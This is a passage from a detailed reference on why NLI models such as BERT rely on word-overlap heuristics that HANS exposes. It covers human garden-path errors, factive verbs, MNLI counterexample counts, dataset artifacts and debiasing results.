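| Same type of sentence, different readers | 57.3% | comma added after "dressed" | 11.5% |

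The percentages are averages over all sentences of each type. The first row comes from 36 students, and the other two rows from separate groups of 16. Readers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Readers who make this mistake often still understand the main clause. In another experiment, 24 students read sentences such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor". They answered about 88% of questions about the main clause correctly (whether the steak fell), but wrongly said "yes" to 62% of questions about the first clause (whether Harry chewed it). Guessing explains many of these answers, because students also said "yes" 49% of the time when the clauses were in the opposite order, which removes the garden path. The garden path added about 13 percentage points.

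Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers repair the sentence only partly. Readers make the noun the subject of the second verb but still treat it as the object of the first. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye tracking in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* to investigate whether readers fail to build the correct structure at all. They attribute the misreadings to competition between structures.

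These results do not mean that people follow the subsequence heuristic, which would give the same answer in all these cases. "Anna dressed the baby" is an unbroken stretch of the sentence with or without a comma, but the comma reduced wrong answers from 57.3% to 11.5%. Plausibility also mattered. Wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 11.1% when the deer "paced in the zoo" instead of running into the woods, although "Bill hunted the deer" was an unbroken stretch in both sentences.

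### Word strings that form a sentence only on their own

In the prepositional phrase and relative clause premises, unlike the garden-path sentences, earlier words prevent the subsequence from being a unit before the reader reaches it. In "The managers near the scientist resigned", "near" makes the scientist part of the subject, so "the scientist resigned" forms a sentence only if the reader ignores what came before. Psycholinguists call such a string locally coherent.

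*Effects of merely local syntactic coherence on sentence processing* (Tabor, Galantucci and Richardson, 2004) tested whether these strings slow readers down. One sentence began "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by". The player received the frisbee, but "the player tossed a frisbee" is, on its own, a sentence in which the player throws it. Replacing "tossed" with "thrown" removes that reading, because "the player thrown a frisbee" is not a sentence. The researchers also tested both verbs with "who was" before them, which makes the structure clear.

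Participants pressed a key to reveal each word. The measure of interference was

(*tossed* − *who was tossed*) − (*thrown* − *who was thrown*),

where each term is the average reading time per word after a correction for word length. Subtracting the difference for "thrown" removes the general cost of leaving out "who was". With data from 40 students, the result was about 50 milliseconds per word, over four words starting at the verb.

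A second experiment kept the verb constant and compared "the prisoner transported" with "the gold transported". A prisoner can transport something but gold cannot, so only the first string makes a plausible sentence. Among 68 students, the interference was about 46 milliseconds per word. In a follow-up with 36 readers, leaving out "who was" raised the rate of wrong "yes" answers to "Did the prisoner transport something?" from 18% to 27%, though the increase was not statistically significant on its own.

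Later work casts doubt on these numbers. *Do local coherence effects exist in English reduced relative clauses?* reports a replication with a much larger sample. It found evidence against a large, immediate slowdown from grammar alone, and only weak evidence for the combined effect of grammar and meaning. This evidence appeared only when readers could go back to earlier words. The replication did find large effects on rereading for some participants, but the paper concludes that the original study had too few participants and probably overestimated the effects. *How Do Syntactic Statistics and Semantic Plausibility Modulate Local Coherence Effects* reports two experiments in which a plausible local string could make reading easier.

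### What the human errors imply about models

The garden-path results show that some of these premises are difficult, so an occasional wrong answer is weak evidence that a model follows a heuristic. They give less support to the idea that models and people fail for the same reason. Christianson's readers had to answer from memory, while an NLI model receives the premise and hypothesis together. BERT also uses the words on both sides of each word from the start, so it doesn't have to commit to a structure before processing the rest of the sentence.

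On HANS as a whole, human errors were spread almost evenly between entailed and non-entailed pairs, whereas the 2019 models made nearly all of theirs on non-entailed pairs. People who simply find the sentences hard should make mistakes on both kinds of pair.

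## How the constituent heuristic fails on clauses the speaker does not assert

Someone can say "If the artist slept, the actor ran" without knowing whether the artist slept. The constituent heuristic still labels "The artist slept" as entailed, because it is a complete clause of the premise. Misreading the sentence structure could explain the mistakes on garden-path sentences, but it cannot explain this one, because even a perfect parser would find the clause "the artist slept". The correct label depends on the word "if", which makes the clause a condition.

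Replacing "if" with "because" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" changes the label but not the shape of the parse tree. The new premise, "Because the artist slept, the actor ran", entails "The artist slept". A system that uses only the tree's shape and the hypothesis's position in it must assign both premises the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

The problem also occurs in ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues quote an MNLI training pair in which a woman is chagrined at a magazine for publishing a column "arguing that liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure". The hypothesis is the columnist's claim, stated as fact. It is a clause of the premise, but the premise doesn't entail it.

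### Five pairs of constructions

HANS has ten subcases for the constituent heuristic, which form five pairs. The hypothesis is the clause in bold.

| Construction | Premise entails the clause | Premise does not entail the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Clause under a subordinator | Because **the banker ran**, the doctors saw the professors. | Unless **the senators ran**, the professors recommended the doctor. |
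| Main clause beside a subordinate clause | Although the secretaries slept, **the judges danced**. | Unless the authors saw the students, **the doctors resigned**. |
| Clause under a verb | The president remembered that **the actors performed**. | The tourists said that **the lawyer saw the banker**. |
| Two joined clauses | The lawyer danced, and **the judge supported the doctors**. | The judges resigned, or **the athletes saw the author**. |
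| Clause with a sentence adverb | Certainly **the lawyers resigned**. | Probably **the artists saw the authors**. |

A subordinator is a word like "because", "if" or "unless" that attaches one clause to another. For the constructions with two clauses, *A* and *B*, a truth table shows the reason for each label.

| *A* | *B* | *A* and *B*; because *A*, *B*; although *A*, *B* | If *A*, *B* | *A* or *B*; unless *A*, *B* |
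|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | possible | possible | possible |
| true | false | ruled out | ruled out | possible |
| false | true | ruled out | possible | possible |
| false | false | ruled out | possible | ruled out |

A premise entails a clause if the clause is true in every case that the premise leaves possible. When "and", "because" or "although" joins two clauses, the only case left is the one where both clauses are true, so the premise entails both. "Because" adds that one event caused the other and "although" adds a contrast, but neither addition makes either clause less certain.

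"If the artist slept, the actor ran" can be true when the artist stayed awake and the actor stood still, so neither clause follows from it. Many linguists think that an ordinary "if" also requires some connection between the clauses. That requirement would make false some conditionals that the truth table counts as true, but neither clause would follow even then.

"Unless" means roughly "if not", so it has the same truth table as "or". "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" is true if the senators ran and the professors recommended nobody, and also if the senators did not run and the professors recommended the doctor. Some readers take "or" and "unless" to exclude the case where both clauses are true, but that reading does not change the labels.

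The main clause of a conditional is easy to get wrong because speakers usually assert their main clauses. BERT correctly rejected about half of the clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", but none of the accompanying main clauses. Some conditionals do assert the main clause. A host who says "If you are hungry, there is soup in the kitchen" means that there is soup whether or not the guest is hungry.

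"Remembered" and "said" differ in whether the clause that follows has to be true. A person can say something false, but "The president remembered that the actors performed, although they never did" sounds contradictory. "Certainly" and "probably" differ similarly. "Certainly" strengthens an assertion, so a speaker who says that the lawyers certainly resigned can't consistently add that they didn't. "Probably" means only that the event is more likely than not, and even an event with a 90% chance of having happened may not have happened.

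A system could label all of these examples correctly by searching the premise for "if", "unless", "or", "said" and "probably", without parsing it. This search would fail on "Whether or not the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which entails its main clause but not its subordinate clause, and on longer sentences where "if" governs some clauses and not others.

### Veridicality and factive verbs

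Linguists call a word or construction *F* veridical if it commits the speaker to the clause *p* that it governs, meaning that *F*(*p*) entails *p*. *F* is anti-veridical, as negation is, if *F*(*p*) entails that *p* is false, and non-veridical if it entails neither. By this definition, *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) classifies "realize" as veridical and "believe" as non-veridical, since people can believe false things. The governing words in the right-hand column of the HANS examples are all non-veridical.

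When Mary asks "Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?", listeners take her to believe that it is, but not if she asks "Do you *think* that Florence is packed with visitors?" Jiang and de Marneffe use this pair in *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* to introduce the problem of working out what a speaker is committed to. "Know" is factive because the speaker takes the clause after it for granted, even in a question or under "not". Linguists say the clause "projects" out of the question or negation.

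A verb's signature records its effect in affirmative and negated sentences. Ross and Pavlick (2019) use eight signatures in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, including these six:

| Signature | Examples | Clause in an affirmative sentence | Clause in a negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ | know that, realize that | true | true |
| +/− | manage to | true | false |
| −/+ | fail to, forget to | false | true |
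| +/○ | show that, confirm that | true | open |
| −/○ | refuse to | false | open |
| ○/○ | think that, say that, hope to | open | open |

The constituent premises in HANS are affirmative, so only the first half of a verb's signature affects their labels. "Confirmed that" isn't factive on this classification, but it would give the same label as "knew that".

A verb can have more than one signature. "She forgot that she had locked the door" implies that she locked it, while "She forgot to lock the door" implies that she didn't. *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) describes an English lexicon that gives "remember that" and "remember to" separate entries for the same reason.

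Governing words also interact. "If the lawyer slept, the judge knew that the actor resigned" asserts neither half of the conditional, but many readers would conclude that the actor resigned. One family of theories predicts that the speaker presupposes only the weaker claim "if the lawyer slept, the actor resigned". Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) compares how 120 people and four large language models handle it, using ratings from 0 to 7. The study collected ratings with and without context and varied how relevant the "if" clause was to the presupposition.

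### Human judgements do not divide verbs neatly

The entailment labels in HANS are less certain than the table of signatures suggests. Ross and Pavlick list "remember that" as +/+, but Kiparsky and Kiparsky, who introduced the term "factive", listed "remember" among verbs that can occur with or without a presupposed clause. Degen and Tonhauser review this disagreement in *Are there factive predicates?* and test whether factive verbs form a class.

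Participants read questions such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?" and rated whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa, using a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (1). The test covered 20 verbs and similar expressions, and the analysis included 266 participants. "Discover" averaged 0.78 and "see" 0.81. Linguists usually class both as factive, along with "reveal". But "acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which they class as only optionally factive, all scored at least as high as "reveal", and "inform" also scored at least as high as "discover". A version with only "yes" and "no" as answers, with data from 436 people, produced almost the same ranking of verbs (a rank correlation of 0.983), so the slider didn't create the gradual differences.

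The same pattern appears in natural text. *The CommitmentBank* (De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) examines clauses under negation, questions and similar operators in 1,200 passages from newspapers, conversations and other sources. Annotators rated how certain each passage's author was of the clause, from −3 (certain it is false) to 3 (certain it is true). Degen and Tonhauser reanalysed 982 of these passages and found that some optionally factive verbs, including "confess" and "show", scored as high as some factive ones.

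World knowledge could have influenced these ratings, so White and Rawlins built the MegaVeridicality dataset from sentences with almost no content. *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (2018) describes the method and extends it to more constructions. Ten annotators read a sentence such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" and answered "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no" to the question "Did that thing happen?" The dataset has since grown to 517 verbs and similar expressions. Degen and Tonhauser also found no clear boundary between the factive expressions and the rest in its ratings under negation, questions and conditionals.

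Most of this evidence concerns clauses under questions and negation, where a veridical verb need not commit the speaker to the truth of its clause, so it doesn't show that "remembered that" fails to entail its clause in an affirmative sentence. But affirmative sentences have counterexamples too. Degen and Tonhauser quote a sentence saying that everyone "knew" that stress caused ulcers before two Australian doctors proved that bacteria cause them. Some linguists treat this "knew" as a report of what people felt sure of. On that view, "know" still entails its clause when used literally.

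### BERT exaggerates a human bias

Ross and Pavlick tested whether BERT's judgements match people's. They took 1,498 sentences from MNLI, containing 137 combinations of a verb with "to" or "that", and made a negated version of each. Each hypothesis was the clause introduced by "to" or "that", with its verb form adjusted where necessary. Three people rated the hypothesis in each of the 2,996 pairs from −2 (definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true).

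People followed the signatures on average, but they often drew conclusions where the signature leaves the truth of the clause open. They inferred that the GAO was unwilling to compromise (1.7 on average) from "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise", and that it was not unwilling (−1.0) from the negated sentence. Ross and Pavlick call this tendency a veridicality bias. Ratings also varied so much from sentence to sentence that signatures explained only about 11% of the variance. The identity of the verb explained about 72%.

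BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI without these sentences, had the same bias in a stronger form. Its accuracy against the human labels was 34% on affirmative sentences and 44% on negated ones. The results for affirmative sentences differed widely between groups of verbs:

| Verbs | What the signature predicts | BERT's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| refuse to, decline to and one other | false | 93% |
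| forget to, fail to | false | 80% |
| know that, realize that and 13 others | true | 62% |
| try to, hope to and 91 others | open | 21% |
| attempt to | open | 11% |

In the last two groups, people's ratings covered the whole range from doubt to certainty, while BERT tended to output "entailment" with near certainty. The constituent heuristic would produce this for clauses under "that", but it can't be the only cause. Agreement was lowest for "attempt to", where the heuristic usually doesn't apply. For example, "He attempted to overcome the sensation" does not contain "He overcame the sensation". The two groups with the highest agreement also contain only verbs with "to", where the hypothesis usually changes the verb form. BERT's success on "refuse to" is therefore weak evidence about whether it would reject a clause copied intact from the premise.

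A second experiment shows that BERT does use the governing verb. Ross and Pavlick replaced the main verb in existing premises and compared BERT's outputs with its outputs for sentences that originally had the new verb. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. With verbs like "fail to", the outputs differed by only 0.04 from those for sentences that originally had the verb, but by 1.32 from those for the whole dataset. For factive verbs, which all take "that" here, the figures were 0.00 and 0.17. A model that followed only the constituent heuristic would have ignored the change of verb before a "that" clause.

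BERT also distinguished "to" from "that". When the replacement produced an ungrammatical sentence, such as "I tried that the department had acted illegally", its outputs stayed close to those for the whole dataset.

Other errors come from gaps in the training data. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) trained BERT to judge whether events happened and found that it failed on sentences whose labels differed from those of similar-looking sentences. In MegaVeridicality, misleading someone to do something implies that they did it, but "mislead" in most other constructions implies that the event did not happen. The training data did not contain the same combinations of verb and construction as the test data. The paper suggests that BERT would probably learn these cases from more examples.

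Networks can learn the distinction when the training data shows it clearly. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) trained models on two-step synthetic inferences. If a verb is veridical and the clause under it entails a second sentence, the whole premise entails that sentence too. If the verb is non-veridical, the premise does not entail it. BERT scored 100.0% on all four combinations of labels. The test examples came from a random split of the same synthetic dataset, so the score shows that BERT could learn the rule for these templates but is weaker evidence that it could apply the rule to new ones.

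### Are the labels too strict?

When a newspaper reports that a company said its finance chief had resigned, readers will normally believe that he did. If entailment covers whatever people would typically infer, as in the 2005 challenge, then perhaps "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does entail "The lawyer saw the banker", and HANS counts a reasonable answer as wrong.

De Marneffe and colleagues provide strong evidence for this objection. They took 642 events from FactBank, a corpus of news reports in which trained annotators had judged from the wording alone whether each event happened. Ten crowdworkers then judged each event, free to use what they knew about the world. At least six of the ten agreed on 500 events. FactBank's annotators had labeled 156 of these unknown, but the crowdworkers judged 94 of the 156 certain to have happened and only 21 unknown.

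Reporting verbs account for much of the difference. Of 45 clauses that came directly under verbs like "say" and contained no word like "may", readers treated 42 (93%) as certainly true or certainly false. All ten readers accepted that James McAlpine had resigned as finance chief of Magna International, because the company said so.

In that example, however, readers had a reason to trust the source. A company knows who its finance chief is, and a newspaper had printed its statement. In HANS, readers don't know who the tourists are or whether they saw anything. De Marneffe and colleagues note that readers might draw the opposite conclusion if a source is known for spreading disinformation. Korman and colleagues require the inference to be justified, and the word of unidentified tourists is weak justification. The MNLI instructions also called for hypotheses that were "definitely correct".

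Non-factive verbs can even make readers doubt a clause. "John thinks that it is raining" may suggest that it isn't, since a speaker who agreed could have said "knows". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found a related effect in 41 open-weight language models and in people. When judging where a character believes an object to be, both were more likely to attribute a false belief if the text used "thinks". The effect in people was about as strong as in the median model (49th percentile). These results are only indirect evidence about entailment, because the task tested which belief readers attribute to a character, but they go against a general rule that readers accept whatever a character thinks.

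Researchers also disagree about which judgements a model should reproduce. Ross and Pavlick want models to match what people infer in context, including their biases. *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) takes the opposite position and trains models on expert-labelled semantic relations, whether or not ordinary readers would agree with the labels. HANS is closer to the Polish dataset here. Even by Ross and Pavlick's standard, a model that always accepts clauses under "said" would be wrong, because people's ratings for the same verb change with the sentence.

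The objection is weaker for the other constructions. For the clause "If the heavy outflows continue", seven of ten crowdworkers in the FactBank study said it was unknown whether the outflows would continue. For "even if a merger isn't consummated", eight of ten left open whether the merger would happen. "Probably" is more debatable, because the 2005 challenge accepted very probable inferences. But readers distinguish probable from certain when they have labels for both. Of the 69 events labeled probable in FactBank, crowdworkers labeled 63 probable and 4 certain.

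McCoy and colleagues collected human judgements separately for each embedding verb in HANS but reported only averages over the whole test, which cannot settle the dispute about "said". Anyone who rejects the labels for reporting verbs and "probably" can leave out those two subcases. The other three still contain 3,000 examples where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

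## Why the heuristics cost almost nothing on MNLI

HANS contains 15,000 pairs for which the heuristics predict the wrong label. The MNLI training set is thirteen times the size of HANS but contains only 261 such pairs, by McCoy and colleagues' count. A model that learns the heuristics from MNLI therefore encounters almost no examples that contradict them, either during training or on a test set collected in the same way.

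### Counting the pairs

McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that support and contradict each heuristic. The heuristics are nested, so the first three rows below all include any pair whose hypothesis is a clause copied from the premise. The last two rows come from subtracting one row from another.

| Hypothesis is | Supporting | Contradicting | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of premise words (lexical overlap) | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
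| an unbroken stretch (subsequence) | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| a complete subtree (constituent) | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |
| made of premise words, but not an unbroken stretch | 884 | 189 | 82.4% |
| an unbroken stretch, but not a complete subtree | 270 | 14 | 95.1% |

The last column is the precision of each heuristic, the share of its "entailment" answers that are correct. For lexical overlap it is 2,158 / (2,158 + 261), or about 89%. Always answering "entailment" would be correct about 33% of the time, the share of MNLI pairs that are entailments.

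The lexical overlap heuristic's 89% precision comes partly from pairs that also fit the two narrower heuristics. Precision falls to 82% on pairs where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words or skips some of them. These pairs make up less than half of the lexical overlap cases but include 189 of the 261 that contradict the heuristic.

HANS keeps its three groups separate, so its subsequence cases correspond to the last row of the table. Of MNLI's 392,702 pairs, 14 are cases of this kind that contradict the heuristic, while HANS has 5,000.

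### The cost in accuracy

Suppose that a model answers "entailment" for every pair that meets the lexical overlap condition and is therefore wrong on all 261 contradicting pairs. Its accuracy on the training set falls by

261 / 392,702 = 0.00066,

or 0.07 percentage points. The development set that researchers usually report has 9,815 pairs. At the same rate, it would contain 6.5 contradicting pairs, so the model would lose six or seven items.

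A model with 84% accuracy makes about 1,570 errors on the MNLI development set, and the six or seven caused by the heuristic would be easy to overlook. The accuracy lost to the heuristic is also well within sampling error, since the standard error of an 84% score on 9,815 items is about 0.37 points, more than five times as large. An error analysis would probably focus on other pairs too. *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) divided the development set into six bands of word overlap and found the most errors among pairs with low overlap.

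Other counts are higher. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 non-entailed MNLI pairs whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found 782 in a subset of about 66,000 training pairs, so the full set has at least that many. The counts may differ because of different counting rules, such as whether "don't" is one word or two. With 782 pairs, the heuristics would lower accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 20 development items, which is still less than one standard error.

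### The cost during training

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs rather than maximising accuracy directly. The loss on each pair is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. A rare mistake could therefore still matter if the loss on it were large enough.

To see how much it matters here, take a model that cannot tell supporting from contradicting pairs and gives all 2,419 of them the same probability *q* of entailment. Merging neutral and contradiction for simplicity, these pairs add

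−(2,158 ln *q* + 261 ln(1 − *q*)) / 392,702

to the average loss. The best choice is *q* = 2,158 / 2,419 = 0.892, which makes the sum about 0.0021. A model that labelled every one of these pairs correctly and with certainty would bring it down to zero, so 0.0021 is the most that training can gain by replacing the heuristic with real understanding. For comparison, a model that gives each of the three labels a probability of one third has an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.10.

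Overconfidence raises the price, but not by much. If the model sets *q* to 0.99, the pairs add 0.0031.

With batches of 32 pairs, as in the BERT recipe, a pair that contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic appears about once in 47 batches, and one that contradicts the constituent heuristic about once in 212. For each pair that contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic, about eight support it and push the weights the other way.

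A model could still learn from such rare examples if it trained for long enough. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and tracked the non-entailed pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. On the development set, accuracy on such pairs levelled off around epoch 10, while average accuracy stopped rising around epoch 5. Fine-tuning usually stops after three or four epochs, when average accuracy has almost finished improving but accuracy on these pairs has not. Tu and colleagues conclude that average development accuracy is a poor guide to when training should stop.

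### Negation accounts for half of the exceptions

Even the 261 pairs are weaker evidence against the heuristics than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. McCoy and colleagues quote the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care", and "This is not a contradiction" with "This is a contradiction".

A model can get these pairs right by adding a second shortcut, which outputs "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation. The pairs then provide no training signal against the first shortcut. The models in the pilot study on NP/S sentences may have used the same negation shortcut.

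With the negated pairs out of the way, 128 contradicting pairs remain, or three per 9,815. Some of them are just the kind of evidence a model would need:

- "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". The two nouns have swapped roles, as in the HANS swaps.
- The pair about Enron executives who were "free to exercise" contradicts the subsequence heuristic.
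- The pair about the columnist's view of education reform contradicts the constituent heuristic.

For each of the three heuristics, MNLI contains counterexamples that no negation rule explains. McCoy and colleagues think there are probably too few of them to keep a model from learning the heuristics.

### The strict heuristics cannot produce a score of 84%

The three heuristics that McCoy and colleagues define apply to too few MNLI pairs to explain models' scores, although they write that high accuracies "may be due to the exploitation of invalid heuristics". The lexical overlap condition, the broadest of the three, holds for 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%. The heuristics don't apply to the other 99.4%.

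A model that followed the lexical overlap heuristic where it applies and guessed at random everywhere else would score about 33.7% on MNLI, compared with 33.3% for guessing on every example. The heuristics rarely apply to MNLI examples, so following them does little to hurt or help a model's accuracy.

What can help across the whole corpus is graded overlap, which treats shared words as a matter of degree. Rajaee and colleagues define it as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise:

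overlap(*P*, *H*) = |*H* ∩ *P*| / |*H*|.

Another common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in both sentences together. The three MNLI pairs quoted at the start of this reference have these values:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
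| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

The strict lexical overlap condition holds only for pairs where the first measure is exactly 1. But every pair has a value on the graded scale, so a statistical link between overlap and the label can influence a model's answer on any pair.

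One experiment suggests that a model can pick up the strict heuristic without seeing any pair it applies to. Rajaee and colleagues turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task for BERT, where "yes" stood for entailment. Before fine-tuning, BERT was right on 57.5% of the entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones, so pretraining had not given it much of a bias. In the setting with 32 training examples, it was right on 98.3% of the entailed pairs and 3.3% of the non-entailed ones. Even if that means 32 examples per label, or 96 in total, a random MNLI sample of that size contains on average only 0.6 pairs with full overlap. BERT must have extrapolated from something else in the sample, and the obvious candidate is graded overlap.

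Yet models don't always answer "entailment" when overlap is high. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on the Stanford corpus. It correctly labelled 83.0% of non-entailed pairs with an overlap of at least 0.8 but below 1, and only 13.3% of those with full overlap. Some of that drop may come from wrong labels, which Rajaee and colleagues say are a particular problem among such rare pairs. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found a similar contrast between datasets. Models trained on MNLI correctly labelled 93.6% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with an overlap above 0.8, but only 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs.

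A pair from the Stanford corpus suggests why the heuristics barely reduce accuracy on MNLI. The premise has two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball, and the hypothesis only replaces "men" with "women". Eleven of the twelve hypothesis words match the premise, and the twelfth is enough to determine the label. A model could do well on such pairs by looking for a hypothesis word that the premise doesn't support and answering "entailment" when it finds none. This strategy is sensible on MNLI, and when every hypothesis word appears in the premise, it gives the same answer as the lexical overlap heuristic.

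*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* suggests that part of the drop on HANS may come from unfamiliar constructions rather than reliance on overlap, because HANS requires knowledge of passives and of adverbs like "probably", which are rare in MNLI. Both explanations could be true, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

Pairs just below full overlap also seem to discourage models from relying on the heuristic. Tu and colleagues removed more and more of the non-entailed training pairs, starting with those with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. The 261 strict counterexamples are about 1% of the removed pairs, so counting them alone understates how much evidence against the heuristic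 MNLI contains.

### How far overlap alone goes

In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) built the closest thing to an overlap-only classifier for MNLI. They joined premise and hypothesis, masked every word that did not occur in both, and trained the pretrained model BART to predict the label from what was left. It scored 56.3%, compared with 86.4% for BART given all the words.

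Other deliberately limited classifiers help put the 56.3% in context. He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained several in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) adds one whose only input is the lengths of the two sentences.

| What the classifier sees | Accuracy on MNLI | Source |
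|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always gives the commonest label) | 35.4% | He and colleagues |
| Sentence lengths | 41.3% | *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies* |
| The hypothesis without the premise | 52.5% | He and colleagues |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 56.3% | Asael and colleagues |
| Shared and unshared words, Jaccard similarity, negation and length | 65.4% | He and colleagues |
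| All words, without their order | 66.1% | He and colleagues |
| Both sentences in full | 86.4% | Asael and colleagues |

The sentence-length figure is for the development set whose genres don't appear in the training data, and the models differ from row to row, so small differences mean little, but gaps of 20 points or more are informative. A classifier that uses only the words the two sentences share scores about 21 points higher than always guessing the most common label, and a model that uses both full sentences scores another 30 points higher.

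Even the 21 points are not all due to the amount of overlap, because Asael and colleagues' classifier also receives the shared words themselves, such as "never" when both sentences contain it. A classifier given only the overlap score would probably do worse.

The full BART model also does well where overlap suggests the wrong label. Asael and colleagues collected the development pairs that an overlap-only classifier gets wrong, and BART was still 79.7% accurate on them, less than 7 points below its overall score. The model may use overlap as one cue among several, but it cannot depend on it for most of its answers.

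A recent dataset shows how hard it is to remove the cue. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 write premises and hypotheses about Southeast Asian culture, and native speakers then checked them. To test for shortcuts, they applied a rule that needs no training. It labels pairs with the highest level of Jaccard similarity as entailment, those with the middle level as contradiction and those with the lowest as neutral. A second rule assigns the labels in the same order by hypothesis length, from longest to shortest.

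Two classifiers filtered the examples, one that saw only a bag of words and one ordinary NLI model. Examples that passed the first round went into a "normal" set. GPT-5.2 rewrote the others under stricter instructions, and those that then passed went into a "hard" set. The scores below are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results, weighting each label by how common it is.

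| English examples | Overlap rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 56.95% | 51.02% |
| Normal set | 54.09% | 39.02% |
| Hard set | 39.66% | 54.04% |

Filtering lowered the overlap rule's score by less than 3 points in the normal set and by about 17 in the hard set. But the length rule works better in the hard set than it did before filtering, which Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute to the larger share of entailments in that set. The different mix of labels also makes it hard to compare the overlap scores of the two sets exactly. After filtering, the mean Jaccard similarity was still highest for entailment (0.41), followed by contradiction (0.34) and neutral (0.30).

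### Where the overlap comes from

The usual explanation is that crowdworkers saved effort. A worker who needs a sentence that is definitely true can delete a few words from the premise. Contradictory and neutral sentences call for new material. Workers can make a contradiction by adding "no" or "never" and a neutral sentence by adding a cause with "because", as He and colleagues note. The premise usually lacks the added word, so most of these hypotheses fail the strict overlap condition. This difference would produce the imbalance in McCoy and colleagues' counts.

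The finished sentences fit this account. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that in the Stanford corpus, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Entailed hypotheses are also shorter: about 60% have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine.

These percentages allow a comparison of the two corpora. The Stanford row and the first two MNLI percentages are based on the assumption that the three labels are equally common.

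| Corpus | Entailed hypotheses with full overlap | Non-entailed hypotheses with full overlap | Precision of the heuristic | Share of all pairs it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 8.8% | 0.2% | about 96% | about 3.1% |
| MNLI | 1.6% | 0.1% | 89% | 0.6% |

The lexical overlap heuristic is more accurate and applies more often on the Stanford corpus. A model that followed it there would be wrong on about 0.13% of all pairs, or 13 of the 9,842 test items.

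The imbalance is well established, but the workers' motive is conjecture. Min and colleagues write only that workers "may have overused" overlap to minimise effort, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* is similarly cautious about whether workers deleted words. Both infer the workers' habits from the sentences they wrote. McCoy and colleagues go further and conjecture that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would make the heuristics attractive. They reason that MNLI covers many genres, so its shortage of counterexamples is unlikely to come from one of them.

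Two results suggest that workers' habits are not the whole cause. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared the standard method, in which workers write the hypotheses themselves, with two alternatives that relied on an automatic measure of sentence similarity. Overlap predicted the label much more strongly under the alternatives. The overlap rule also scored 57% on the unfiltered version of SEA-NLI, even though GPT-5.2 has no reason to save effort and its instructions forbade high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis.

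Part of the link between word overlap and entailment may come from entailment itself. A sentence that follows from another is usually about the same people and events, so it tends to use the same words, whoever writes it. Dataset designers can limit this overlap. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), which uses four photo captions as the premise, kept only hypotheses with at most half of their content words in those captions. This removed the trivial entailments two years before HANS, but it also removed every pair that could have been used to test whether a model resists the heuristic.

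## The HANS test of four models in 2019

MNLI has too few counterexamples to show whether a model follows the heuristics, so McCoy and colleagues generated their own for HANS. They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. For each heuristic, every model predicted entailment for at least 84% of the examples in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

### Design and scoring

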